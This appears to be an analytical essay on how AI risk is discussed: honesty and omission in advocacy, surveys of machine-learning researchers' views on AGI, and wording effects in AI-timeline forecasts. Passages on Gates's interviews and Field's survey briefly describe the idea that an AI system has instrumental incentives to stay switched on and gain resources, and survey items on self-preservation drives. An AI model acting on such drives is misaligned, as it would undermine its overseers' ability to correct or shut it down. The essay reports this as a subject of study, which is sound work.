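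The last objection is that people lose credibility when their confident forecasts fail. Roger Schank had to admit in public that he had not done in ten years what he said he would, and the same could happen to people who forecast disaster. How much credibility they should lose depends on the probability they gave. Suppose one speaker puts the chance of catastrophe by a certain year at 90%, another at 20% and a sceptic at 1%. If no catastrophe happens by then, the sceptic gave that outcome a 99% chance and the first speaker only 10%, so the result favours the sceptic by about ten to one. The second speaker gave it 80%, so the sceptic gains very little over that forecast. Listeners may not judge this fairly, though, and may remember only that somebody predicted doom.

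MIRI's forecast is conditional on somebody building misaligned superintelligence, so it can't be proven wrong just because a date passes. But this also means that listeners can't tell whether the claim is right until it is too late to act on it. Soares points out that being less direct has a drawback too, because a campaigner who talks only about biological weapons this year will have trouble persuading the same politician next year that the main danger was always something else.

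### Lying, leaving things out and choosing what to stress

The dispute over whether cautious speakers are liars conflates false statements, misleading omissions, emphasis and tone. A false statement is one the speaker believes to be untrue. A misleading omission contains only true statements but leaves out something the listener could reasonably expect to hear, leaving the listener with a false belief. Choosing an emphasis means selecting the true things that matter most for the purpose at hand. Tone is how calmly or urgently the speaker says any of it.

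Leahy and Alfour count hiding one's beliefs as lying when it predictably leads people to believe false things, whatever the speaker intends. *On lies and liars* widens the definition to anything that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker thinks. It allows exceptions, such as bluffing in a game, misleading a murderer about where a friend is, or deflecting questions about one's private life. Huppert and Levine, whose work Chicago Booth describes, similarly define dishonesty as communicating in a way that fosters false beliefs, so dodging a question can count as dishonest.

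These definitions cover real deceptions that a narrow definition of lying would miss, but they are also too broad. One critic of the 2023 post takes iron supplements once a week. People who are not told this will assume the critic doesn't, yet nobody would call the silence a lie. The critic appealed to the philosopher Paul Grice, who observed that people in conversation expect each other to say what the purpose of the exchange requires. On that view, an omission is dishonest when the listener was relying on the speaker to mention the matter.

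Nathan Robert Howard and Nick Laskowski take a compatible position in their article "Honesty and Bad Faith". According to the University of Maryland's *Nick in Political Philosophy* (2026), they argue that acting honestly means "pursuing an activity according to rules you're entrusted to follow". The rules differ between activities. Poker players may bluff, while a witness in court swears to tell the whole truth because the court depends on it.

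Even when people agree on the rules, the facts of a case can be hard to establish. Commenters on the 2023 post argued over Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, who was asked at a Senate hearing about catastrophic risks from AI and when they might arrive. He said, in effect, that he did not know. One commenter thought this was at best misleading if he held the views they expected him to hold. Another thought the question was about timing, which would make his answer a straight one, and a third thought he had avoided the question without lying. None of them showed what he privately believed. One of Christiano's colleagues argued that people should not allege bad faith without very strong evidence, because nobody can continue a discussion with someone whose words they refuse to take at face value.

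### A grant application about "robustness"

Suppose a researcher privately thinks there is a 20% chance that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. She applies for a grant to study robustness, meaning how well a system copes with conditions unlike those it learned from. Her test case is software that reads medical scans and makes mistakes when a hospital buys a new scanner. Her application does not mention that she chose robustness because a far more capable system that failed in unfamiliar conditions could do enormous harm.

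Whether she has been honest depends on what the funder asked and what she wrote.

| What she does | Example | Is it honest? |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a false statement | She writes that she sees no serious danger in advanced AI | No |
| Omits something misleadingly | The form asks for the gravest risk her work addresses, and she names only misread scans | No, because the funder will take her answer as complete |
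| Chooses an emphasis | The form asks how the project would help hospitals, and she writes only about hospitals | Yes, if she expects it to help them and will spend the money on it |
| Chooses a tone | She gives the 20% figure in one dry sentence near the end | Yes, if the sentence is clear |

"Robustness" has an accepted technical meaning, so using the word is not in itself deceptive, and the project would be useful even if the catastrophe never came. A hospital funder is choosing between ways to make scans more reliable, and the applicant's estimate would not help it choose. But if she planned to spend half the money studying whether AI systems resist being switched off, the funder would be paying for work it had not agreed to, even if every sentence in the application were accurate.

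She should also give a fuller answer if the funder's director asked her over lunch whether the foundation should worry about AI. The director would be deciding how seriously to take the whole subject, and an answer about scanners would leave out what she thinks matters most. She could say that she puts the chance of catastrophe at about one in five, that many colleagues would give a lower number, and that her project addresses a small part of the problem.

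Leahy and Alfour would probably still object to the hospital application. If a thousand researchers with the same fear each write an honest proposal about scanners, the funder will wrongly conclude that hardly anyone in the field is worried, even though no single applicant has misled it. This is a good reason for the hospital applicant to state her estimate publicly, such as on her website or in a survey, but a weaker reason to put it in every application, where it may be irrelevant to the question on the form.

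Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, offers a way to decide such cases without predicting everyone's reactions. In *“PR” is corrosive; “reputation” is not* (2021), she distinguishes protecting a reputation, or honour, by keeping to a fixed standard and trying to be known for it, from managing public relations, which means trying to guess which words might upset somebody and avoiding them. Salamon thinks managing public relations reinforces itself and tends to stop people communicating anything at all.

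A researcher managing her public relations might delete "catastrophe" in case a reviewer laughs, then "safety" because it suggests catastrophe, and finally avoid the subject even when asked directly. If she cared instead about her reputation in Salamon's sense, she might resolve never to misstate her estimate of the danger and to give it whenever anyone asks. She could then write about hospitals without worrying that she was hiding something.

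Salamon offers no data, and her essay has few examples. One later reviewer accepted that upholding a standard and avoiding upset are different tasks, and that the second has no natural limit. The reviewer was less sure that everyone who tries to avoid upset starts to see threats everywhere. The distinction also leaves open which standard to adopt. A scientist could, as a point of honour, discuss in public only what experiments have established. She would keep to a fixed rule and be known for it while keeping her 20% estimate private.

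## How researchers react to talk of AGI

People who favour cautious terms assume that "AGI" puts researchers off, and many people who prefer to speak frankly have also found researchers reluctant to discuss it. But a researcher who changes the subject may dislike the word, doubt that anyone will build such a system soon, or never have heard why it might matter. A milder term helps only if the researcher dislikes the word. Otherwise, the researcher needs evidence for the forecast or an explanation of why AGI might matter.

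### Accounts from 2022

Rob Bensinger of MIRI argued in 2022 that information about AGI was spreading far too slowly among machine-learning researchers because those who changed their minds about it rarely told their colleagues. He thought they feared sounding like weird outsiders and seeming to attack their own field. Few scientists were used to forecasting a technology or to giving up a line of research because of its long-term effects.

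Bensinger also thought that researchers wanted AI to sound momentous, because that made their own work important, but also wanted to sound serious, which meant playing AI down. He said that some avoided choosing between the two by putting AGI off to an indefinite "someday", or by promising, without saying how, that AI would cure cancer. Others called any discussion of the future irresponsible, or steered the conversation towards whether "AGI" was the right label.

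One reader, who had worked in a large technology company's AI laboratory, said colleagues there found it distracting and rude when somebody raised AGI safety, even over lunch. They were distracted because it was a deep question and they had other work to do, and they thought it rude because it implied that work they cared about was harmful for reasons they had never thought were their business. Raising the subject also lowered the speaker's status, because colleagues would wonder whether the speaker was one of "those LessWrong people", meaning users of a web forum where much discussion of AI risk takes place. They assumed such people had objectionable politics and ignored people who were suffering now.

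The same reader doubted that better arguments would help, because most engineers take up a moral issue only when their peers reward them for it. The reader's example was an open letter condemning Yannic Kilcher, which many well-known people signed within a day. Kilcher had trained a language model on a message board full of hate speech and used it to publish more than 30,000 posts without disclosing that a machine had written them. Researchers were willing to take a public stand in this case, but the harm was of a kind their field already recognised.

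*A Bird's Eye View of the ML Field*, a guide to the field's culture from the same period, blamed the AI winters for making talk of AGI less acceptable. It compared AGI to nuclear fusion, which also has a long history of overpromising, and noted that physicists can discuss strange and distant possibilities without embarrassment. Companies had become somewhat more tolerant of the term than universities had, and Sam Altman had recently tweeted that AGI was "gonna be wild".

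These accounts come from people who wanted more discussion of AGI and were explaining why others would not join in, so they are better evidence of how such conversations felt than of what the other people thought. Some of Bensinger's readers gave explanations that had nothing to do with embarrassment. One, who worked in high-frequency trading, found the arguments about AI risk unconvincing and suspected they were popular in some circles because the people they convinced were the ones who kept discussing them. Another had tried to learn about the subject but found much of the material old, long or vague, and could not tell which parts were worth the time.

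Readers also disagreed about whether strangeness was the problem. One pointed out that Elon Musk's early warnings about AI were a reaction to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a sober book from a university press. Bensinger agreed that the book had been extremely important, but said that only its tone was academic and its contents were about as strange as science fiction gets. If he is right, researchers and other educated readers will accept very odd claims if they are presented carefully.

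All this testimony describes the field before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

### How many know what the letters stand for

In *My hobby*, Leo Gao (leogao, 2026) describes a disagreement with friends in late 2024 about how isolated they were from other people's concerns. Gao claimed that even at NeurIPS, the largest gathering of AI researchers, half the people would not know what AGI was. He stopped people in the hall at the conference and asked them what AGI stood for. Of the 38 who answered, 24 (63%) knew.

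Gao's claim was therefore a little too strong, but his result surprised many people who saw it online. Even if he had picked his 38 people at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 77%. He repeated the survey with 115 people at NeurIPS 2025, but he did not report in his essay what percentage knew.

One sceptic found the 2024 result implausible. DeepMind and OpenAI had presented many papers at NeurIPS for years and talked openly about AGI, so the sceptic thought nearly every researcher must have heard the term. The sceptic believed that those who failed to answer were dismissing it as hype. Another reader admitted that, if a stranger at a conference asked whether they knew the term AGI, they would probably say no just to hear what the stranger said next.

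Gao tried to guard against this by asking what the letters "stand for" instead of what AGI "means", since someone might refuse to define a term they considered meaningless. Most of those who didn't know said so, and he thought they looked confused rather than scornful. A few guessed "artificial generative intelligence", and one suggested "Amazon general intelligence". Gao left out two people who said they knew but walked away before answering. Counting both as correct would raise the share only to 65%.

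The sceptic would have expected at least 95% to know. For that to be true, twelve of the fourteen people who gave no correct answer must have been pretending not to know, which is hard to believe. Language might explain some of the gap. Gao did not record where people came from, but he thought this explanation unlikely because researchers who speak other languages usually know the English technical terms.

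The survey suggests that a sizeable minority had no reaction to the term because they did not recognise it. It did not measure the attitudes of the majority who did. *My trip to NeurIPS 2025*, an attendee's account, exaggerates this result when it says that "few people at NeurIPS even know what AGI stands for". Most of the people Gao stopped at the 2024 conference did know.

### Two posters out of 5,630

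Researchers at NeurIPS present most of their papers by standing beside a poster and answering questions. Alex Reisner of The Atlantic counted two posters that mentioned AGI among the 5,630 at the 2025 conference. The attendee estimated that about half a dozen posters, or 0.1% of the total, were about AI safety.

These numbers show that researchers rarely use "AGI" to describe finished work, but they don't prove that researchers avoid the word or measure how many are working towards AGI. A paper about a faster way to train image generators has no particular reason to mention AGI, even if its author thinks about it every day. Reviewers also expect a paper to claim only what its experiments support, and critics of the term, such as Julian Togelius, want researchers to name specific abilities instead.

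Landymore's *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They're Creating* summarises Reisner's article, which reported that many attendees at the same conference spoke in grand terms about the risks of AGI while overlooking ordinary problems such as fake videos. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made a similar complaint in her keynote, "Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?" When an audience member objected that everyone already knew about the immediate risks she had described, she replied that she kept hearing people discuss "mass unemployment versus human extinction".

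Tufekci and Bensinger make opposite complaints about the field, three years apart. The field had changed in between, but they were probably also listening to different people. Tufekci and Reisner heard prominent researchers such as Yoshua Bengio, while Bensinger was writing about ordinary researchers who kept their views private.

### Talking to researchers for an hour

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, took a more direct approach and put the argument to 97 AI researchers in interviews in February and March 2022. Gates chose 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and found the other five through recommendations. Each conversation lasted 40 to 60 minutes, according to *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates's later attempt to work out which conversations go well.

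Gates asked about the alignment problem (how to make an AI system pursue the goals people intend) and about instrumental incentives. A system with almost any goal has an instrumental incentive to stay switched on and gain resources, because both would help it reach that goal. Gates found that most of the researchers had not thought much about the world more than fifty years ahead or heard of AI alignment. Five or six months later, 51% reported that the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs.

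The researchers discussed AGI for most of an hour, and half of them remembered the conversation as having changed something, which makes it hard to believe that researchers cannot bear the subject. But very few people accepted the invitation, and Gates said this biased the sample towards friendly people. The invitation offered money for taking part in a study of how researchers see "AI and the future of the field", and did not mention AI safety. Somebody who finds talk of AGI rude might well have ignored the email, or accepted without knowing that AGI would come up.

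The 51% is also self-reported, and a lasting effect on someone's beliefs does not necessarily mean agreement. Gates had no comparison group of researchers who spent an hour discussing something else. Gates later searched the interviews for signs that would predict a researcher's interest in alignment, but called the process messy and gave up on publishing all the steps.

### Which texts researchers liked

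In December 2022, Gates and Collin Burns published a small pilot study, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* They chose authors at random from the 2021 NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR conferences and gave them several introductions to AI safety. Participants rated, among other things, how much they liked and agreed with each text. Most texts had 28 readers, and some had 29 or 30.

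The readers preferred texts aimed at a machine-learning audience. These tended to be more technical and less philosophical, and were usually written by machine-learning researchers. This supports the approach of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described dangers as faults that an engineer could study.

It is less clear what the readers were responding to. A technical text by a fellow researcher differs from a philosophical essay in its author, vocabulary, examples and often length. Gates and Burns also chose mostly short texts written for this audience, so they tested few texts of other kinds. One commenter noticed that two unpopular pieces, by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, were perhaps the most direct about the risk of human extinction. Researchers may dislike that directness, but length could also explain the reaction to Carlsmith's report, which takes more than an hour to read.

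The same commenter warned that a gentler introduction, one that leaves out catastrophe, might persuade more researchers to work on safety but lead them to problems that have little to do with catastrophe. The study measured how much readers liked a text, but a funder would also want to know what those readers worked on a year later.

### Severin Field's survey

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey, found less concern among experts who knew less about AI safety. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written NeurIPS papers, and 111 replied. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

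Field defined AGI for them as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. He took nine common objections and beliefs from 42 of Gates's interviews and asked people how far they agreed with each. The answers include these:

| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% |
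| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| People can always turn off an AI that behaves badly | 35% |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% |

The share of respondents who called the risks overstated and the share who thought researchers should be concerned about them add up to 120%, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since a risk can deserve attention even if the people most vocal about it exaggerate it. Someone who holds both may sound hostile when another person predicts catastrophe in conversation, but sympathetic in a survey.

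Field also asked when people should build AGI. Only 7% answered "never", while 42% chose "eventually, but not soon", and the rest wanted it soon or as fast as possible. Few of these researchers rejected the goal, at least as Field had defined it. But the question offered no answer for people who considered the term meaningless.

Many respondents did not know the ideas behind the warnings. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or knew it only by name, and the same was true of 63% for "instrumental convergence", the idea that different goals lead to the same drives. (The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of the term, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) Field also found that 43% were unfamiliar, on the same scale, with "empirical risk minimization", a basic concept in the theory of machine learning, so some of the ignorance is ordinary specialisation.

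Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with alignment research than from disagreement with it, but his data support this only modestly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for only about 5% of the variation in the answers. For the alignment problem, a much better-known idea, the correlation was −0.10.

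The sample included about ten safety researchers, who knew the terms and were far more worried than everyone else. Even a group that small could produce much of a correlation this size.

Respondents who thought existing methods could produce AGI were less likely to call it too far away to worry about (correlation −0.31). Familiarity with alignment or instrumental convergence had no statistically significant relationship with that answer. Explaining instrumental convergence to someone who thinks language models won't lead to AGI may not change their mind about the timing.

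Field also ran a small experiment in which he randomly assigned each person to read one of four passages: an account of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook; Bill Joy's essay on dangerous technologies; Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast of the near future; or a Wired article about preventing the misuse of AI, which mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. People answered the same questions before and after reading. They rated Russell's passage the most plausible, but none of the passages changed their views by a statistically significant amount.

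Field could easily have missed a moderate effect, because only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each passage. The passages were also short, while Gates had talked to each person for most of an hour. The result therefore doesn't prove that arguments fail. It fits the former laboratory employee's belief that researchers respond to their peers more than to arguments, but it would also fit if good arguments work slowly.

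Few of the written comments complain about vocabulary. One person said that a passage "extrapolate[s] naively from a graph". Another compared its reasoning to Ray Kurzweil's habit of extending trends in computer hardware until they reach the human brain. A third insisted that the current approach does not lead to general AI. These people understood the forecast and thought it was wrong. They would presumably have objected just as much if it had used the term "transformative AI".

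### AGI as a research aim

The AAAI, the main American scientific society for AI, gathered 24 experienced researchers between summer 2024 and spring 2025 to examine 17 topics, including AGI. It also surveyed 475 people, 53% of them from North America and 67% of them academics, according to The Decoder, an AI news site. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that another 19% worked for companies.

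Most respondents (76%) thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would achieve AGI. Field similarly found that only 27% thought existing methods could produce it. The two surveys used different samples and questions, but both found widespread doubt that current methods would lead to AGI. Respondents with these doubts may still have expected AGI to come from other methods, so the surveys don't show that most researchers thought it impossible. Both surveys also predate the advances of 2026, so they are a poor guide to what researchers think of current systems.

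Respondents to the AAAI survey also chose between designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits and pursuing AGI directly. The first option won by 77% to 23%. The choice was lopsided, so the result is weaker evidence of a rejection of AGI than some people have taken it to be. Hardly anyone would say they want an unacceptable balance of risks and benefits, and OpenAI, which pursues AGI more openly than almost anyone, would say it wants both AGI and an acceptable balance. The 23% is still interesting because those respondents chose AGI over an alternative that sounded so reasonable.

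Another survey, *Research Community Perspectives on “Intelligence” and Large Language Models* (2025), collected complete answers from 303 researchers in language processing, machine learning, cognitive science, linguistics and neuroscience. Only 16.2% saw developing intelligent systems as a research goal. The word "general" and the abbreviation "AGI" had nothing to do with that result, so it helps to separate researchers' views of the goal from their reactions to its name. Most of them study language, learning or the brain for other reasons. A researcher trying to improve translation into Swahili, for example, may find AGI irrelevant without finding it offensive.

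That study also found that 29% considered current language systems intelligent, and that people who wanted to build intelligent systems were more likely to think so. Researchers who believe the field has already made progress may find the goal more sensible, or people who have spent years on it may be more inclined to see progress.

### Disliking the word and keeping the goal

Some researchers object to the term AGI itself. In 2026 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Columbia University, New York University and the company Distyl called AGI a flawed concept, as reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*. They argue that evolution made human intelligence highly specialised, and that people think their intelligence is general only because they cannot see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, for example, is brilliant at chess compared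 with other humans but not with a computer.

LeCun and his colleagues would replace AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", a goal at least as ambitious as most versions of AGI. Such a system would learn to outperform people at any important task they can do, and would also handle tasks they cannot. They would judge progress by how quickly a system learns something new. They doubt that today's standard language models will reach this goal, because errors build up as such a model predicts further ahead, and they prefer systems that learn a model of how the world works.

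Bensinger described arguments over the label as a way to avoid talking about the future. That is sometimes unfair. LeCun and his colleagues rejected the label "AGI" but still considered advanced AI possible, and they then proposed a superhuman goal and a way to reach it.

By 2026 researchers were also arguing about AGI in prestigious venues where the topic would once have seemed out of place. Early that year *Nature* published an essay claiming that AGI had already arrived. Marcus and two colleagues objected in the same journal that the essay had redefined the term. Neither side seems to have thought that using the term would harm their standing as scientists.

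In October 2026, a few hundred researchers, laboratory executives, activists, funders and politicians met in Berkeley for The Curve, an annual conference on AI. In *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, Pariser (2026) describes people openly discussing how soon superintelligence might arrive and whether humans would lose control of it. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said, "Long timelines aren't what they used to be." One panel began with a scenario in which AI agents write most of the code by early 2027.

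People who attend such a conference have chosen to spend a weekend on the subject, so they don't represent the average author of a NeurIPS paper. Much of the conference also took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it, so some speakers may have been frank only because nobody could quote them by name. Still, the 2022 description of AGI as a forbidden topic no longer fits the people who build the leading systems.

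### An experiment that would separate the reasons

Field gave each group an entirely different text. If one had worked better, he could not have told whether the author, the argument or a single word was responsible. To find out, an experimenter would have to change one thing at a time.

Suppose the organisers of a conference invite researchers to a talk about a system that could do nearly all the mental work of skilled professionals. Half of the invitations call this system "AGI", and the rest give only the description. Independently, half say the speaker expects such a system by 2030, and the rest give no date. Half of the researchers first read a page explaining, in technical language, why such a system might be hard to control, while the others read an equally long page on an unrelated topic. Half are told that their colleagues will see who has signed up, and the rest can sign up privately.

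A few weeks earlier, the organisers would have asked everyone which ideas on a list they knew, including an invented one to catch people who claim to know everything. They would then record who signed up for the talk, and ask how competent the speaker seemed and how likely such a system was. The results should differ depending on which explanation is right.

| Main reason for reluctance | What the organisers would see |
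|---|---|
| Dislike of the word | More people sign up when the invitation leaves out "AGI", with or without a date |
| Disbelief in the forecast | The name makes little difference, but the 2030 date puts people off, and most consider it unlikely |
| Ignorance of the argument | The explanation attracts more people, mainly those who had not met the idea before |
| Fear of what colleagues will think | Fewer people sign up when the list is public |

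Several of these could be true at once. A researcher may dislike "AGI" because she has heard so many bad forecasts that used it. In that case, the term would mainly put off people who doubt the forecasts.

The experiment would need far more people than Field had. If 50% signed up after one wording and 40% after the other, the organisers would need about 780 people to have a good chance of detecting the difference. They could use the same 780 to test the date, the explanation and the public list, because each of these also divides the whole group in half. They would need about 3,100 people, half of them newcomers, to detect a ten-point difference between the explanation's effect on newcomers and its effect on people who already know the idea.

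At Field's response rate of 10%, getting 3,100 responses would take 31,000 invitations, more than the 29,000 people who attended NeurIPS in 2025. The organisers would do better to approach people in the conference hall, as Gao did, because most of the people he approached agreed to answer.

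## How wording changes the forecasts researchers give

Nobody has tested how wording affects researchers' willingness to discuss AGI, but AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has tested how it affects their forecasts. In October 2023 it surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. "High-level machine intelligence" and "full automation of labour" mean almost the same thing, but the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second only by 2116.

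### The two questions

AI Impacts randomly assigned researchers a question about either HLMI or full automation, and analysed 1,714 answers about HLMI and 774 about full automation. The HLMI group estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply" than people, while the full automation group estimated when "for any occupation, machines could be built" to do the work better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts told both groups to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being acceptable on a jury.

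The groups reached these definitions differently. Researchers in the HLMI group were first told to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". The others, who got no such instruction, first forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated, and estimated a date for that too.

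Only 15% of invited researchers took part, which could have made both dates too early or too late. The low response rate is much less likely to have created the gap between the dates, because random assignment should have given the two groups a similar mix of people.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts also varied the form of the answer. Half of the researchers, again chosen at random, estimated how many years it would take for the chance of an event to reach 10%, 50% and 90% (the fixed-probability version). The rest estimated the chance that the event would happen within each of three periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years (the fixed-year version). Someone who thinks there is an even chance within 20 years should answer "20 years" when asked about 50%, and "50%" when asked about 20 years.

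Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published the median answers before any processing:

| What researchers estimated | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
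| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (full automation) | 50% | 10% |

Researchers asked to name a year typically gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years. Those asked for a probability typically put the chance at 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40. After Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers, the estimated time to a 50% chance was 17 years for the first wording and 34 for the second. This 17-year difference is larger than the 13 years by which the combined HLMI forecast moved between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT.

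This is a framing effect in the strict sense, since both versions concern the same event under the same definition. An earlier team had already found this effect in all its prediction questions in 2016. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues found no clear guidance on which version produces more accurate forecasts, so they averaged the two in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

Non-experts can be far more sensitive to how a question is asked. In a 2023 study, some college graduates first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave the risk of human extinction from AI as "1 in" some number. Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. Katja Grace, who has led all the AI Impacts surveys, writes in the organization's *FAQ* that she doubts AI researchers would react so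 strongly, but she lists their inconsistent answers among the surveys' main limitations.

### How three answers become a curve

Each researcher gave three pairs of a time, *t*, and a probability, *p*. To estimate what that person would have said about other years, Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma curve, *F*(*t*), which starts at zero and rises towards 100%. Two adjustable numbers set its shape and how far it stretches over time. The fitting procedure picks the two numbers that make this sum as small as possible:

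(*F*(*t*₁) − *p*₁)² + (*F*(*t*₂) − *p*₂)² + (*F*(*t*₃) − *p*₃)²

They then averaged the probabilities from everyone's curves for each year. If three people's curves are at 90%, 50% and 10% in 2047, the combined forecast for that year is 50%.

Adamczewski objects that a curve with two adjustable numbers usually cannot pass through three points. For example, one researcher gave a 90% chance of an event within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When Adamczewski used curves that match every answer exactly, however, the combined forecasts hardly changed. The gap between HLMI and full automation is also clear in the unprocessed answers, so the fitting did not cause it.

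The date 2116 comes from averaging forecasts that differed widely. Adamczewski found that many researchers considered full automation by 2080 or 2100 almost impossible, while many others considered it almost certain. The average could therefore reach 50% in 2116 even if few researchers thought the odds were even.

### Could one person hold both forecasts?

If we read the definitions strictly, the chance of full automation by any given year must be at least as high as the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. Yet the researchers' combined forecasts gave full automation the lower chance. Each person answered only one of the questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but random assignment makes it very likely that many would have if they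 had answered both.

HLMI covers every task, so it includes the parts of a job that one might not think of as tasks, such as a head nurse deciding what to do next or noticing that a plan is going wrong.

The same inconsistency appeared in 2016 in forecasts about a single job. Researchers gave even odds that HLMI, which could do every task, including AI research, would arrive within 45 years. Yet the median forecast for automating the work of an AI researcher was 80 years among those who had studied in Europe and more than 100 among those who had studied in Asia or North America.

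Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what explains the gap. They point out that only the HLMI group had to assume there would be no major disruption to science, which could make HLMI look closer. By Adamczewski's calculation, the combined forecast for full automation reached only 20% by 2051, while the forecast for HLMI reached 50% by 2047. If HLMI implies full automation, the chance of full automation by 2047 is at least 50% multiplied by the chance of avoiding disruption. To keep the result at or below 20%, researchers would have to give science no more than a 40% chance of getting to 2047 without a major disruption. That seems much too pessimistic for the assumption to be the main explanation.

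Grace and colleagues also mention a more plausible cause, the order of the questions. Someone who has just named the hardest job to automate and given a date for it can hardly give an earlier date for all jobs, while someone asked about "every task" may never think of the hardest one. An older survey shows how much those last few tasks can matter. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 about the tasks that humans are paid to do. The median forecast gave a 50% chance that AI could automate 90% of these tasks in 25 years, and 99% of them in 50 years.

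"Machine intelligence" may also make people think of a computer in a laboratory, and "labour" of kitchens, building sites and hospitals. They may therefore have overlooked physical work when they answered the HLMI question, although its definition includes it. However, when researchers in 2023 named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, the largest group of answers (91) was in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences (77). If physical work were the main reason for the late labour forecast, one would expect more of them to have named manual trades.

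Legal and social barriers should not affect the forecasts, because AI Impacts told both groups to ignore adoption. But that instruction is easier to forget when thinking about a surgeon, who needs a licence and the patient's trust, than when thinking about an abstract task. To measure how much each factor contributes, AI Impacts could leave out the questions about particular jobs for half of the full-automation group, or swap the two names and keep the definitions.

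### The gap in other years

AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. All four surveys found a large gap.

| When researchers answered | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
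| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap recurred across surveys, so it is clearly not a fluke. But the survey team asked almost identical questions each year, so any effect of their order would have recurred too, and the repetition does not help identify the cause. The forecast date for full automation is also unstable, moving 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier by 2023. Fewer researchers answered that question, with only 97 responses in 2016 and 202 in 2022.

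All these forecasts are now dated. Even the newest survey's respondents answered nearly two years ago, and its authors think it probably included too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which have been publishing less at the venues it drew on. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected too little. In a 2025 survey cited by *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of experts gave AI only a 30% chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems by 2040. AI has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems.

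### What the newer surveys ask

More recent surveys use other terms and definitions. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked experts and skilled forecasters about AGI. Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times what a person would cost. The median forecast for its arrival was 2050.

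The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026 and defined AGI much less strictly, as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of those polled, 22% said AGI already existed and another 44% expected it within five years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

The old abbreviation HLMI has also acquired a new meaning. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* defines it as AI that is better than humans at every *cognitive* task, which excludes physical work. Forecasters in the project's earlier survey about 2025 gave a median date of 2030 for HLMI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that those who expected HLMI by 2030 had predicted developments in 2025 about as well as those who expected it later.

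These dates range from "already" to 2050, but each survey had different respondents, so the spread does not measure the effect of the definitions. Each date also comes from a single definition. AI Impacts still asks about both tasks and occupations. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey about whether machines could have experiences, used both fixed-year and fixed-probability questions.

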